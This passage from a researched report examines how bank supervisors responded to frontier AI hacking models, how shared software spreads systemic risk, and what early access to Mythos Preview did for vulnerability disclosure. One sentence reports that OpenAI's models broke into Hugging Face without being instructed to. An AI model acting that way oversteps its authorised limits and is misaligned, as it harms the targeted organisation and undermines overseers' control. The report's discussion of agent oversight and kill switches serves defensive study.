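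Japan's request of 22 May gave the most unusual advice, which was that top managers should consider suspending services or systems if their firm can no longer manage its defence, MLex (2026) reports. Shutting down payments harms a bank's customers at once, so managers may wait too long unless the supervisor has told them beforehand that it can be the right choice.

| Authority and date | Deadline | Patching | Software and suppliers | Recovery | Boards and top managers |
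|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, 7 July; letter from Buch | Action plan by 31 October | Faster and at scale, starting with systems exposed to the internet | Identify technology assets, including third-party and open-source software | Regular tests; suggested exercises cover fast attacks, zero-days and supplier failures | Check that budgets, staff and tools are sufficient |
| UK authorities, 15 May; FCA | None | Fix flaws more quickly, more often and at scale | Identify and monitor outside applications, libraries and services | Be able to recover quickly | Understand the risks well enough to set strategy |
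| Australia, April; APRA | None | Timely patching | Keep an inventory of AI tools and uses; map suppliers and their suppliers | A credible fallback where AI supports critical operations | Know enough about AI to challenge management |
| Hong Kong, 2 June; HKMA's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) | None | Check whether current arrangements can cope with faster attacks | Assess suppliers' defences | Review recovery plans; reconsider a separate third backup | No separate board duty |
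| Singapore, 17 April and 5 May; Waystone and Oh | None reported | Check whether policy keeps pace; use temporary protection where no patch exists | Know all critical systems and outside dependencies | Backups that nobody can alter; regular recovery tests | Commission a review |
| Japan, 22 May; MLex | None reported | Assign extra staff | Decide which critical systems to protect first | Prepare for shutdowns | Consider suspending services |
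| India, from 27 April; All About Fintech | Gap assessment and plan by 30 June | Close gaps by set dates | Map where AI already touches the firm's data | None reported | Approve the assessment |

The ECB and the UK, Australian and Hong Kong authorities all ask for faster or better patching, but none of their texts sets a deadline in days. CISA gave US federal agencies two weeks to patch Copy Fail. A fixed limit is risky for a bank because a hurried update can stop payments, just as an attack can. The ECB and the UK authorities both warn banks to keep their systems stable while they speed up patching. Without a fixed limit, though, a slow bank can easily argue that its patching is "timely". A supervisor could reduce this problem without a universal limit by asking each bank to set its own limits for different systems and report how often it misses them. The ECB partly does this by suggesting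 that banks set measures and tolerance thresholds for their risks, including ones related to more frequent patching.

### What examiners ask

In an examination, a supervisor's staff look at a bank's records and question the people who run its systems. They can demand documents, tell the bank to correct the problems they find and, in serious cases, start enforcement. Examinations are the first of the tools discussed so far that can reveal when a bank promises to patch quickly but doesn't.

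By June, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were using routine examinations to ask how banks use AI. They asked banks to map its use in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions checks, according to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). They also asked whether a bank could shut down an AI system, who had the authority to do so, and how the bank would leave a vendor after a security breach. One source said AI now came up in every examination.

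The examiners were gathering information and were not yet telling banks what they could or could not do. Sources said that AI was moving much faster than regulators normally learn and write rules, so formal guidance might be out of date by the time it appeared. That is a fair reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but it doesn't explain why the agencies could not publish their questions, which would have helped banks not due for an examination soon.

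By October the questions had become more specific. Three US regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used AI agents in their cyber defences, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. (An AI agent carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.) *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter. A brief Chinese-language account, *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (CFi.CN, 2026), names the three as the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It adds that the regulators asked how banks limit, monitor and approve agents' actions, and whether banks can reconstruct an agent's decisions afterwards.

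Recent attacks made these questions more pressing. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face that summer without being told to.

Supervisors are asking banks for two things that conflict. The ECB, the UK authorities and MAS all encourage banks to consider using AI in their defences, because people may be too slow to stop an automated attack. But an AI agent that can isolate machines or install patches needs wide powers over the bank's systems, and it could do a lot of damage if it made a mistake or an attacker took it over. APRA found that firms had not yet adapted their access controls to agents. A "kill switch" only partly helps, because using it during an attack would also turn off some of the bank's defences,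 and the bank would need staff who can take over by hand.

US examiners were asking about AI agents before any formal guidance covered them. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, the federal banking agencies had left agents out of their guidance all year, and a group of state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Bowman said on 29 September that boards and managers should actively prevent cyber incidents, but that oversight should depend on a bank's size and complexity.

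### Rehearsing a breach

Supervisors can use a crisis exercise to find problems they might miss when reviewing a bank's plans and documents. For example, the person authorised to shut down a system may not answer the phone at night. The exercise itself requires little of the bank beyond taking part, but the supervisor can then require the bank to fix what went wrong.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, is developing a framework for such tests, in which banks will practise responding to and recovering from a successful attack. It reasons that faster and more intense attacks make breaches more likely, so banks need to practise recovery as well as prevention. HKMA planned a first trial with selected banks for late 2026. It also told banks that had chosen not to keep a third, specially protected copy of their data to reconsider.

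The ECB likewise tells banks to assume that attackers will get past their outer defences. According to Anand and colleagues, by October the ECB and the Bank of England were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they feared serious disruption sooner than they had previously expected. An executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months.

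In June and July, Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, and its markets regulator, ASIC, held nine roundtables with more than 380 organisations of all sizes. Their paper *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) reports that participants considered slow decisions about as dangerous as weak technology. It advises boards to decide in advance who can shut down systems, which services to restore first and what to tell customers. If a board would debate such a decision for the first time during an attack, the paper advises the firm to treat that as an urgent gap.

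A roundtable lets small firms hear from large ones, but firms rarely describe their worst weaknesses in front of competitors and regulators. The two supervisors therefore learned more about what worried the industry than about how well any one firm would cope.

### Rules for technology suppliers

Banks depend on cloud and software companies whose systems they cannot fully inspect, so some governments have given financial authorities powers over those companies.

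In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to assess cyber threats and prepare for attacks, and some must hire testers who imitate real attackers, as Linklaters explains. DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities oversee suppliers that they designate as critical. The authorities can inspect these suppliers, recommend changes, and demand information, with fines for suppliers that refuse to provide it. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using its service.

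A supervisor would struggle to use that last power against a large cloud company, because banks could not quickly switch to another provider. The information supervisors can collect is more useful in practice. In 2026 the three authorities began asking critical suppliers how they identify and reduce AI-related cyber risks, and will use the answers to plan their oversight, according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI*.

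Under the UK's critical third parties regime, the Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England and the FCA can then set rules for the services these suppliers provide to the financial sector, require information from them and direct them to act. On paper, these powers are stronger than the EU's power to recommend. But the May statement did not rely on them, and told financial firms to manage the risks from their suppliers themselves.

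Both regimes apply to companies that banks depend on, so they could cover an AI developer that sells an important service to banks, but not one whose model is merely useful to the banks' attackers. They also don't help much with free software like the Linux kernel, because it has no single supplier to designate. Copy Fail put nearly everyone who uses Linux at risk, but supervisors can only ask each bank to know where it uses such software and to install the fixes.

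### What supervisors could check for themselves

Few financial supervisors have said they could use the restricted models. In Singapore, Tan told parliament on 5 May that the government had no access to Mythos. It was instead working with partners who had the model. Tan was also "not aware" of any local bank with access, which suggests that the government would have had to learn of any such access from the bank or from Anthropic.

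The US Treasury asked Anthropic for access in April so it could look for flaws. The UK authorities could draw on AISI, which had tested Mythos Preview. The ECB's July letter came with a list of thirteen documents, mostly from cyber agencies and industry groups, and the ECB cited no test of its own.

Relying on others can be reasonable, since a specialist institute can test a model better than a bank supervisor can. Supervisors mainly need to know how exposed each bank is, and access to the model would not help them find out unless they could also run it on the bank's systems. But second-hand information arrives late and lacks detail. A supervisor that has never used such a model may also find it hard to judge whether a bank has searched all its code, as it claims.

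The HKMA openly acknowledged an "information asymmetry" as events move quickly in several countries. Reducing it is one of the main aims of its task force on AI-driven cyber risks, which brings together authorities, banks and cyber experts. Singapore's taskforce of MAS and the banking association, announced on 28 July, goes further by running trials of advanced AI tools, according to Charltons Quantum's *MAS and ABS Establish AI Risk Taskforce*. The trials let officials see directly what such tools find.

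Supervisors also take much of what they know about banks on trust. An action plan describes what a bank intends to do, and an examination covers only a sample of its systems. APRA criticised firms for relying on point-in-time checks and sampling to assess their AI systems, because those systems change over time. The same objection applies to a supervisor who examines a bank once a year, because new flaws appear every week.

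Confidentiality rules limit what supervisors can share. In the United States, an examiner's findings about a bank belong to the agency, and the bank generally may not publish them. EU law generally lets supervisors tell outsiders what they learn from banks only in summaries that don't identify individual banks. These rules encourage banks to be frank with supervisors, since publishing a weakness would attract attackers and frighten depositors. But a supervisor that finds the same dangerous setup at three banks can usually give other banks only a general warning, and customers learn nothing about their own bank.

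Competition law can limit what banks share with each other. APRA had asked large lenders to share tools and insights with smaller ones, according to Cyber Daily's *APRA instructs major lenders to share cyber insights* (2026). But APRA and ASIC advise firms to seek an exemption from Australia's competition authority before sharing commercially sensitive information, so a large lender could need an exemption before doing what APRA asked.

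### The dispute over American examiners

On 3 June, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, told Bessent in a letter that his deregulation was leaving banks more exposed to AI-enabled attacks. The letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) cites press reports that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30% and that CISA had lost almost a third of its workforce. CISA scans banks' internet-facing systems for flaws, so its staff losses could weaken banks' defences as well as their oversight.

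Warren also objected to a rule that the OCC and the FDIC proposed in October 2025. The rule would narrow the meaning of an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal basis for much of what examiners can make a bank do. Examiners could act on a weakness only if it was likely to cause material harm to the bank's finances, and possible or plausible harm would no longer be enough. She argued that likely harm is hard to show for a flaw nobody has exploited yet. She added that Bowman had already made similar changes at the Federal Reserve.

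Under the proposal, cybersecurity failings can count as unsafe. The administration's general argument for the change is that examiners should focus on serious financial risks and spend less time on banks' procedures and paperwork. Warren wrote that Bessent and the banking agencies had "merely convened a meeting" and asked Anthropic for the model, but she left out Trump's executive order of the day before, which told the Treasury to set up a vulnerability clearinghouse. The Treasury is not known to have replied publicly to her eight questions.

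Her objection to the rule is the strongest part of the letter. A large bank could lose its payment systems for three days, leave millions of customers without money and still be in good financial shape. If examiners must show probable harm to the bank's own finances, they may have no grounds to act on the underlying weakness before such an outage. Slow patching also shows up in a bank's procedures long before it causes a loss.

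The evidence on staff cuts is thinner. Warren does not identify an attack that more examiners would have prevented. AI was reportedly coming up in every bank examination that June, but that is little evidence of how thoroughly anyone checks the banks' answers. It would help if the agencies published how many security weaknesses examiners found before and after the cuts, and how long banks took to fix them, which they could do without naming a bank.

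## How one flaw can disrupt many financial firms at once

Supervisors mostly examine banks one at a time. But banks buy much of their software from the same companies and pay each other through the same systems, so a flaw that one bank could cope with may be dangerous when twenty have it. Officials raised this worry soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At international meetings in Washington in April, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us", according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*.

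### Twenty banks and one component

Suppose twenty banks each have a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, so that a breach at one bank makes a breach at another no more likely, the chance of five or more in the same year is about 1 in 26,000. This figure is the sum, over every k from 5 to 20, of the number of ways to pick k banks out of twenty multiplied by 0.02^k × 0.98^(20 − k).

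Suppose instead that all twenty banks run the same component, and that the only risk is a 2% chance a year that attackers get through it. Attackers would then breach all twenty in 1 year out of 50.

In both cases, each bank has a 2% risk and the average number of breaches is 0.4 a year. A supervisor who examined each bank separately would see no difference. But five or more breaches in one year are about 500 times more likely when the banks share the component.

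Patching greatly changes the odds. The last two rows of the table cover the case where a fix exists and each bank has some chance of installing it before the attackers arrive.

| Assumption | Chance of five or more breaches in a year |
|---|---|
| Separate risks of 2% per bank | 1 in 26,000 |
| Half of each bank's risk comes from a shared component | 1 in 100 |
| All of the risk comes from a shared component | 1 in 50 |
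| The same, but each bank has a 75% chance of patching in time | 1 in 85 |
| The same, but each bank has a 90% chance of patching in time | 1 in 1,200 |

Going from 75% to 90% makes a widespread breach about fourteen times less likely, but only if the banks patch independently. If they are all waiting for one supplier to send the fix, they are all late together, and the chance goes back to 1 in 50.

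The example leaves out that a breach doesn't always stop a bank from working and that some banks matter far more than others. The risk is also not a fixed 2%, because attackers choose their targets and timing, and better AI models could raise it.

The example also leaves out the benefits of sharing. A widely used component may be safer than twenty that banks build themselves, because more people check it and one fix works for every copy. If sharing cut each bank's yearly risk of failure from 2% to 0.5%, all twenty would still fail together in 1 year out of 200. An individual bank would be right to accept that trade, but a central bank might prefer that banks use a wider variety of components.

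### Suppliers that banks don't know they share

Financial firms often use the same or very similar technology, so one flaw can lead to a cluster of successful attacks, according to the European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The board watches over the EU's financial system as a whole.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a staff note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) likewise worry more about the scale of attacks than about new kinds. AI can find a flaw in widely used software faster and help attackers use it against many more targets at once.

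Firms that buy from different suppliers can still be exposed to the same flaw. For example, two banks may use rival payment programs that run on the same cloud service and check passwords through the same third company. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* warns that a varied list of direct suppliers can hide this dependence, and that no single firm or country can see all of it.

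The EU's DORA rules require many financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, which should help supervisors find suppliers that many firms share. But the ESRB notes that some firms are exempt and that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain, including open-source components. The Copy Fail flaw, for example, was in a part of Linux that few banks would have thought to list.

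Individual banks also have too little reason to look for shared flaws. Suppose that a thorough search of a common software library costs $3 million and would save each of twenty banks $1 million. Together they would gain $17 million, but no single bank would spend $3 million to save $1 million. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for coordinating searches and sharing the results. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published it as a bulletin.

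### From one bank to the rest

Firms that don't share the flaw can still suffer from it. Banks settle what they owe each other through central systems, such as TARGET for euros and CHAPS for large payments in pounds. If a big bank can't send its payments, other banks don't receive money they were counting on for their own payments. They may have to borrow, run down their reserves or hold back payments, which can delay wages and house purchases.

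A failure of the central system is worse because banks can't easily switch to another one. Adrian and colleagues cite two disruptions that didn't involve AI, a TARGET outage in February 2025 and a technical problem at CHAPS in 2023, and say that such disruption can spill into core markets. An attack could last longer than a technical fault because the attacker may keep trying to bring the system down again.

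Trouble can also spread through loss of confidence. Banks lend out most of their deposits, so even a sound bank can run short of cash if enough customers withdraw at once. Depositors can't tell whether their bank has the flaw they have just read about, and moving their money is an easy precaution. Supervisors would find it hard to calm them by naming the safe banks, since depositors would then suspect the banks that weren't named.

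In the mildest of three hypothetical scenarios described by the ESRB, criminals use AI to rob smaller banks, cryptocurrency firms and other lightly protected institutions. Most banks lose little and only one fails, but customers of small banks move their deposits to large ones in case their own bank fails next. Rating agencies then downgrade small banks in general, which raises borrowing costs even for those that were not attacked.

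In the second scenario, foreign intelligence services spy on large banks and financial authorities for a long time without disrupting anything. The system itself breaks down only in the third, when a hostile state launches coordinated attacks on payment and settlement systems and spreads false information to increase the panic. The ESRB presents the scenarios as aids to discussion, not forecasts, and gives no probabilities for them.

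### When the repair causes the outage

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so a bank has to choose between testing the patch properly and installing it quickly. If a model turns the patch into a working exploit within a day and the bank needs a week for its tests, the bank is exposed for at least six days. If the bank skips the tests, a faulty patch may take down its systems.

The European Systemic Risk Board (2026) issued a formal warning about this choice on 25 June. It expects the choice to become more common, because many serious flaws at once could overwhelm procedures that banks designed for a few urgent patches at a time.

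The number of reported flaws is rising. Aldasoro and colleagues counted new critical vulnerabilities, those that score at least 9 out of 10 for severity, in a US government database. They found about seven a day from 2018 to 2021, ten a day from 2022 to 2025, and almost twenty a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. They caution that the count also reflects a growing software industry and more people looking for flaws. The latest figure also covers only seven weeks. No bank runs all of the affected software, but banks still have to work out which of the roughly twenty new flaws a day affect them.

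CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 is the best-known accident of this kind. The ESRB cites estimates that it cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, more than $5 billion. The update itself was the shared component. If all twenty banks install the same untested patch on the same night, they can all fail the next morning without any attacker.

Other defensive measures can add up in the same way. A bank that suspects a payment processor has been hacked might sensibly disconnect from it. If all the processor's customers do so within an hour, its service stops, even if the intruder reached only one unimportant machine. The Dubai paper makes the general point that steps which protect one institution can together make a disruption worse. Authorities therefore have good reason to agree in advance on who should disconnect first and who should tell the rest.

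### How much of this the official bodies have measured

Few of the measurements in the official reports come from the financial system. The ESRB's main evidence on AI models is AISI's test on a simulated company network, and the ESRB acknowledges that there is little data on what the models do in the real world.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that attempting a complete attack with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000, based on the roughly 100 million tokens it would use. Other leading models would cost about a fifth as much, and the cheapest ones $50 to $100, though the cheapest models had not completed AISI's simulated attack. GPT-6.2 Astra has since beaten AISI's much harder network for a small fraction of the Mythos Preview estimate.

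Figures on real attacks are less closely tied to frontier models, and the attacks counted here all happened before Mythos Preview existed. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that the average intruder in 2025 needed 29 minutes to move from the first machine to others on the network, 65% less than a year earlier. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intruders, but the figure explains why officials doubt that people can respond fast enough without automated help. Liz Oakes said in a Bank of England speech in May that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reported more than 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 the year before.

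Whether AI will help attackers or defenders more is still a matter of judgement. The ESRB expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term, and defenders to benefit more later. Aldasoro and colleagues are more cautious and say the costs "may favour attackers", because an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to protect every system. They think the outcome depends on who gets access to the best models, who can afford to run them and what incentives each side has. Their caution fits the evidence better, since no one has yet measured how often either side wins when both have a frontier model.

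These bodies also depend on others for news. The ESRB's 7 July report still said that Anthropic had suspended its newest models for all customers, even though the US government had withdrawn the export order a week earlier.

### What they recommend

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In late August he wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. The FSB's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) says cyber risk is the most immediate concern and that governments should prioritize the safe release of models.

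The letter also asks firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal" (reported in Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). This means rebuilding them on empty machines, in case an intruder has left something behind in the old ones. The Dubai paper adds that a bank must be able to trust its restored data and transaction records. A bank that reopens quickly but with altered balances would pass the errors on to every bank it pays.

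The Bank of England has done the most to turn its warnings into tests. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said in July that recent advances in AI had increased the risks to financial stability. The Bank told firms to act on its May joint statement with the Treasury and the FCA, according to MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026). UK Finance (2026), the industry's trade body, said the Bank was also preparing to consult on how firms manage cyber risk.

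In November the Bank said its 2027 stress test of firms' operational resilience would include threats from frontier AI. It is also planning an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate if several cyber incidents happened at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The exercise is particularly useful because testing each bank alone can't show what happens when all of them contact the same regulator or software company at the same time.

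| Body | Main conclusion | For financial firms | For authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board, August | AI is adding to cyber risk at a time when markets are already fragile | Strong response and recovery; resilient suppliers | Support safe release and use of models |
| European Systemic Risk Board, June and July | A source of systemic risk, with no fully effective remedy yet | Update security plans; commit boards to the work | Protect payment and settlement systems; help EU firms get access to models |
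| BIS bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues, July | Costs may favour attackers | Use frontier models to review code and fix flaws | Coordinate searches; rehearse attacks through suppliers |
| Bank of England, July and November | Risks have increased | Act on the May statement | Test firms in 2027; rehearse simultaneous incidents |
| IMF note by Adrian and colleagues, June | The main danger is scale, through shared technology | Limit how far an intruder can get; automate defence | Work with companies and other countries |
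| Dubai Financial Services Authority, autumn | Shared dependencies can stay hidden | Recover in a way that others can trust | Build shared evidence and tools |

The IMF note and the BIS bulletin give their authors' views, and the Dubai paper says it does not represent the regulator's policy. The other documents are official positions, but neither the FSB nor the ESRB can give orders to banks or AI developers. The FSB says it is looking at what it can do within its mandate.

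### Sharing across borders

The ESRB is the most direct about access, asking for measures to give the EU and its member states adequate and timely access to new models. It warns that if only some countries or types of firm had access, the EU's single financial market would start to split, and the weakest firms could endanger the rest. It also thinks other governments could use access to put pressure on Europe. In the news release quoted by PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026), it calls for more European "capacity, expertise and strategic autonomy".

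Adrian and colleagues worry about a similar gap between rich and poor countries. They add that governments can't rely only on restricting a few tools, so firms need defences that still work once attackers have the same models.

Everyone agrees on sharing more information, but it is unclear what they would share. Aldasoro and colleagues call cross-border sharing "indispensable" but admit that geopolitics limits it, especially for intelligence about threats. The FSB's members include the United States and China, and a list of unpatched flaws in payment software would help each country defend its own banks and attack the other's.

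Agreements on less sensitive matters are more realistic. Authorities can tell each other which suppliers many banks depend on, what went wrong in past incidents and whom to contact in an emergency. The EU already has a framework for coordinating its financial authorities in a major cross-border cyber incident. In May, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 countries promised to share more information and map the cyber risks from AI models.

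In April Bailey also asked when it would be best to set rules, since acting too early could miss the target or distort the technology, and acting too late could let things get out of control. By December some people in Europe were impatient for action. On 3 December, Clancy (2026) reported in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that there were calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

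There is a good case for the second demand because, in the twenty-bank example, a faster supplier protects all twenty banks, whereas a faster bank protects only itself. European authorities could use their DORA powers over critical suppliers for this. But a supplier that rushes its fixes could cause another outage like CrowdStrike's, so authorities should consider how it releases fixes as well as how quickly. For example, it could send each update to a small group of customers first, which would slightly delay the fix for the rest but keep a faulty one from reaching everybody.

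### Losses so far

As of early December 2026, no AI-driven attack is known to have disrupted the financial system as a whole. The ESRB says that most cyber incidents in finance have affected one institution without impairing the wider system. It thinks this was partly because attacks were expensive, seldom succeeded and rarely overlapped, all of which AI could change. The hacks of South Korean banks that CrowdStrike linked to AI tools in October are a sign that attackers are trying to use AI against banks, but the hacks are not known to have spread through the financial system.

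The largest recent loss came in late October, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, Futurism reported in November.

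In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft is weak evidence that frontier models can break into banks by finding unknown flaws. It shows more about the risks of the AI agents that supervisors are encouraging banks to consider for defence. The Dubai paper advises firms to judge such an agent by what it can reach and what it has permission to do, because a less capable model with access to money may be more dangerous than a more capable one without it.

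The theft also resembles the ESRB's mildest scenario, in which cryptocurrency firms suffer catastrophic losses while the wider system keeps working. But the theft is weak evidence of how well banks would cope, since they don't depend on Binance to settle their payments. The CrowdStrike outage cost large American companies a similar amount and came closer to a systemic event, because one supplier's mistake stopped many firms at once.

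## What early access did for defenders and how long the advantage lasts

The argument for restricting models that can hack is that it gives defenders a head start. How much this helps depends on how quickly defenders can find and patch flaws.

### A race in two stages

Suppose defenders find a certain flaw at rate d, attackers find it at rate a, and defenders who know about it patch it at rate r. A rate of 4 a year means an average wait of three months. Defenders find the flaw first with probability d/(d + a). If they do, they finish the patch before attackers find the flaw with probability r/(r + a). Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that the patch comes before any attacker knows about the flaw.

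With d = 1, a = 1 and r = 4, the chance is 1/2 × 4/5, or 40%. If AI makes defenders four times faster at finding flaws, but the extra reports overwhelm the people who write patches and slow them to a quarter of their old speed, d rises to 4 and r falls to 1. The chance is then 4/5 × 1/2, still 40%.

| Situation | d | r | a | Chance of patching first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 4 | 1 | 40% |
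| Faster discovery, slower patching | 4 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Faster discovery, patching keeps up | 4 | 4 | 1 | 64% |
| Attackers get the model too, patching keeps up | 4 | 4 | 4 | 25% |
| Attackers get the model too, slower patching | 4 | 1 | 4 | 10% |

If attackers also get the model, defenders end up worse off than before AI, even if patching keeps up. Attackers who search faster can find a flaw before defenders do, or before defenders finish patching it, whereas the model only helps defenders find flaws unless it also speeds up patching.

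The formula assumes the two sides search independently and at constant rates. In practice, teams with similar models may tend to find the same flaws first. The formula also assumes disclosure doesn't help attackers. If a leaked report made attackers four times faster while defenders were still writing the patch, the 40% in the second row would fall to 16%. Finally, the formula treats the race as over when the maker releases the patch, although users still have to install it. The real chances are therefore probably lower than those in the table.

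### What changed at the firms with access

The best evidence on what early access achieved comes from Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London. He collected 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, nearly all of them from the international catalogue of vulnerabilities. He matched each flaw to the firms whose products it affected, to the people credited with finding it (where he could identify them), and to two lists of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

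Mosk counts thirteen firms as having early access: Anthropic, the eleven partners it named in April, and IBM. He mainly compares them with 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025. He also compares them with 26 large firms from other countries, including Oracle, Intel and five banks. He ends that comparison in May, because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June.

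The main calculation compares the proportional growth in disclosures between the firms with access and the Chinese firms, from the six months before the launch to the six months after it. If the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the difference is the effect of access.

Before the launch, each firm with access disclosed about 29 flaws a month. Disclosures then rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Errors that crash a program are the easiest for AI to find, because the crash confirms the error. The increase also included harder flaws, such as missing permission checks, which a searcher can recognise only by understanding what the software is supposed to do.

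The firms were probably publishing recent flaws rather than old ones they had held back. A software maker usually reserves a catalogue number when it confirms a flaw and publishes the entry later. The median time between those steps fell from 75 days to 22, whereas clearing a backlog would have increased it.

The firms' own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month per firm to 32. But Mosk attributes only about a third of the total rise to them. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, from 18 a month to 54, and most of that increase came from people who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Some of these newcomers may have worked for other Glasswing partners. Others probably used public AI models, in which case part of the rise would have happened without Mythos Preview.

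By the available measures, repairs did not slow down. Outside researchers report flaws through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes them on to software makers. Relative to other makers, the firms with access fixed these flaws at least as fast as before, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors still took a median of one day to ship fixes for flaws in these firms' software. Both measures cover only disclosed flaws, so they miss any still waiting for a patch.

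Established outside researchers shifted from the partners' code to other firms' code. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had earned credit for at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than one who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. Few gave up the work altogether. This shift could help firms without access, since skilled people were now searching their software instead. But even those who had mostly searched the partners' code each reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

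### Whether attackers did less damage

Mosk finds no sign that publishing more flaws helped attackers, and attackers used a smaller share of the partners' flaws than before.

| Outcome at firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms, to May |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down about two-thirds | No significant change |
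| Share exploited within three months | No significant change | Down about two-thirds |
| Share already under attack when published | Down about 70% | Down about 60% |
| Number exploited | No usable estimate | No significant change |

The last row matters most to anyone who runs the software. If attackers exploit 6 of a firm's 300 flaws one year and 6 of its 600 the next, the share halves, but customers face just as many exploited flaws. Something like this seems to have happened. Both before and after the launch, the partners together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

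This is still mildly good news, because an industry scoring system rated the new flaws about as likely to attract attacks as the old ones. The number of the partners' flaws with a public exploit also rose by about two-thirds, so attackers had more material, but they did not visibly use more of it.

The fall in the share doesn't show that early access prevented attacks. Mosk calls it suggestive, but says the counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall. The partners had only about four zero-days a month. Attackers had also developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch, so any reduction would appear later.

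### How well the comparison holds up

Anthropic's partners are mostly big technology companies with large security teams and plenty of money for AI tools, so they might have found more flaws in 2026 even without early access. Mosk checks for this in several ways. Partners and the comparison group showed no significant difference in trend in the months before early access began, and the analysis finds no effect when it uses a pretend launch date a year earlier. Leaving out any one partner doesn't change the result much.

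Chinese firms also could not use Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Anthropic released in February. When Mosk allows for a separate effect from that month, the increase linked to Mythos Preview falls from about 120% to about 60%. Under a different statistical method, nearly all of the increase is linked to Mythos Preview. The model seems to have helped, but how much is uncertain.

The Chinese firms are also an imperfect comparison group. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for more than two-fifths of the Chinese firms' flaws in the main period, while the firms with access include Microsoft, Google and Apple. China also requires makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and restricts what researchers may publish. If the government had tightened these rules in April, the firms with access would have looked better for reasons unrelated to AI. Mosk found that Chinese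 firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, the opposite of what tighter rules would be expected to cause. But public data cannot include flaws that the authorities kept entirely secret.

The comparison of attacks is especially weak for China. In the main period, attackers used only eight flaws in the Chinese firms' products within three months of publication, compared with 59 in the partners' products. Attacks on Chinese products also tend to come to light months later.

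The other large firms are more like the partners, and compared with them the rise in disclosures is only about 40%. That figure could be too low, because at least one of the 26 already had the model. Cloudflare had used it to find 2,000 bugs by 22 May, according to Anthropic, and was presumably one of the unnamed organisations that got access in April. Yet Cloudflare published no flaws in the catalogue in April or May. It runs much of its software itself and can repair it without telling anyone, so the catalogue doesn't show some of the work that early access made possible.

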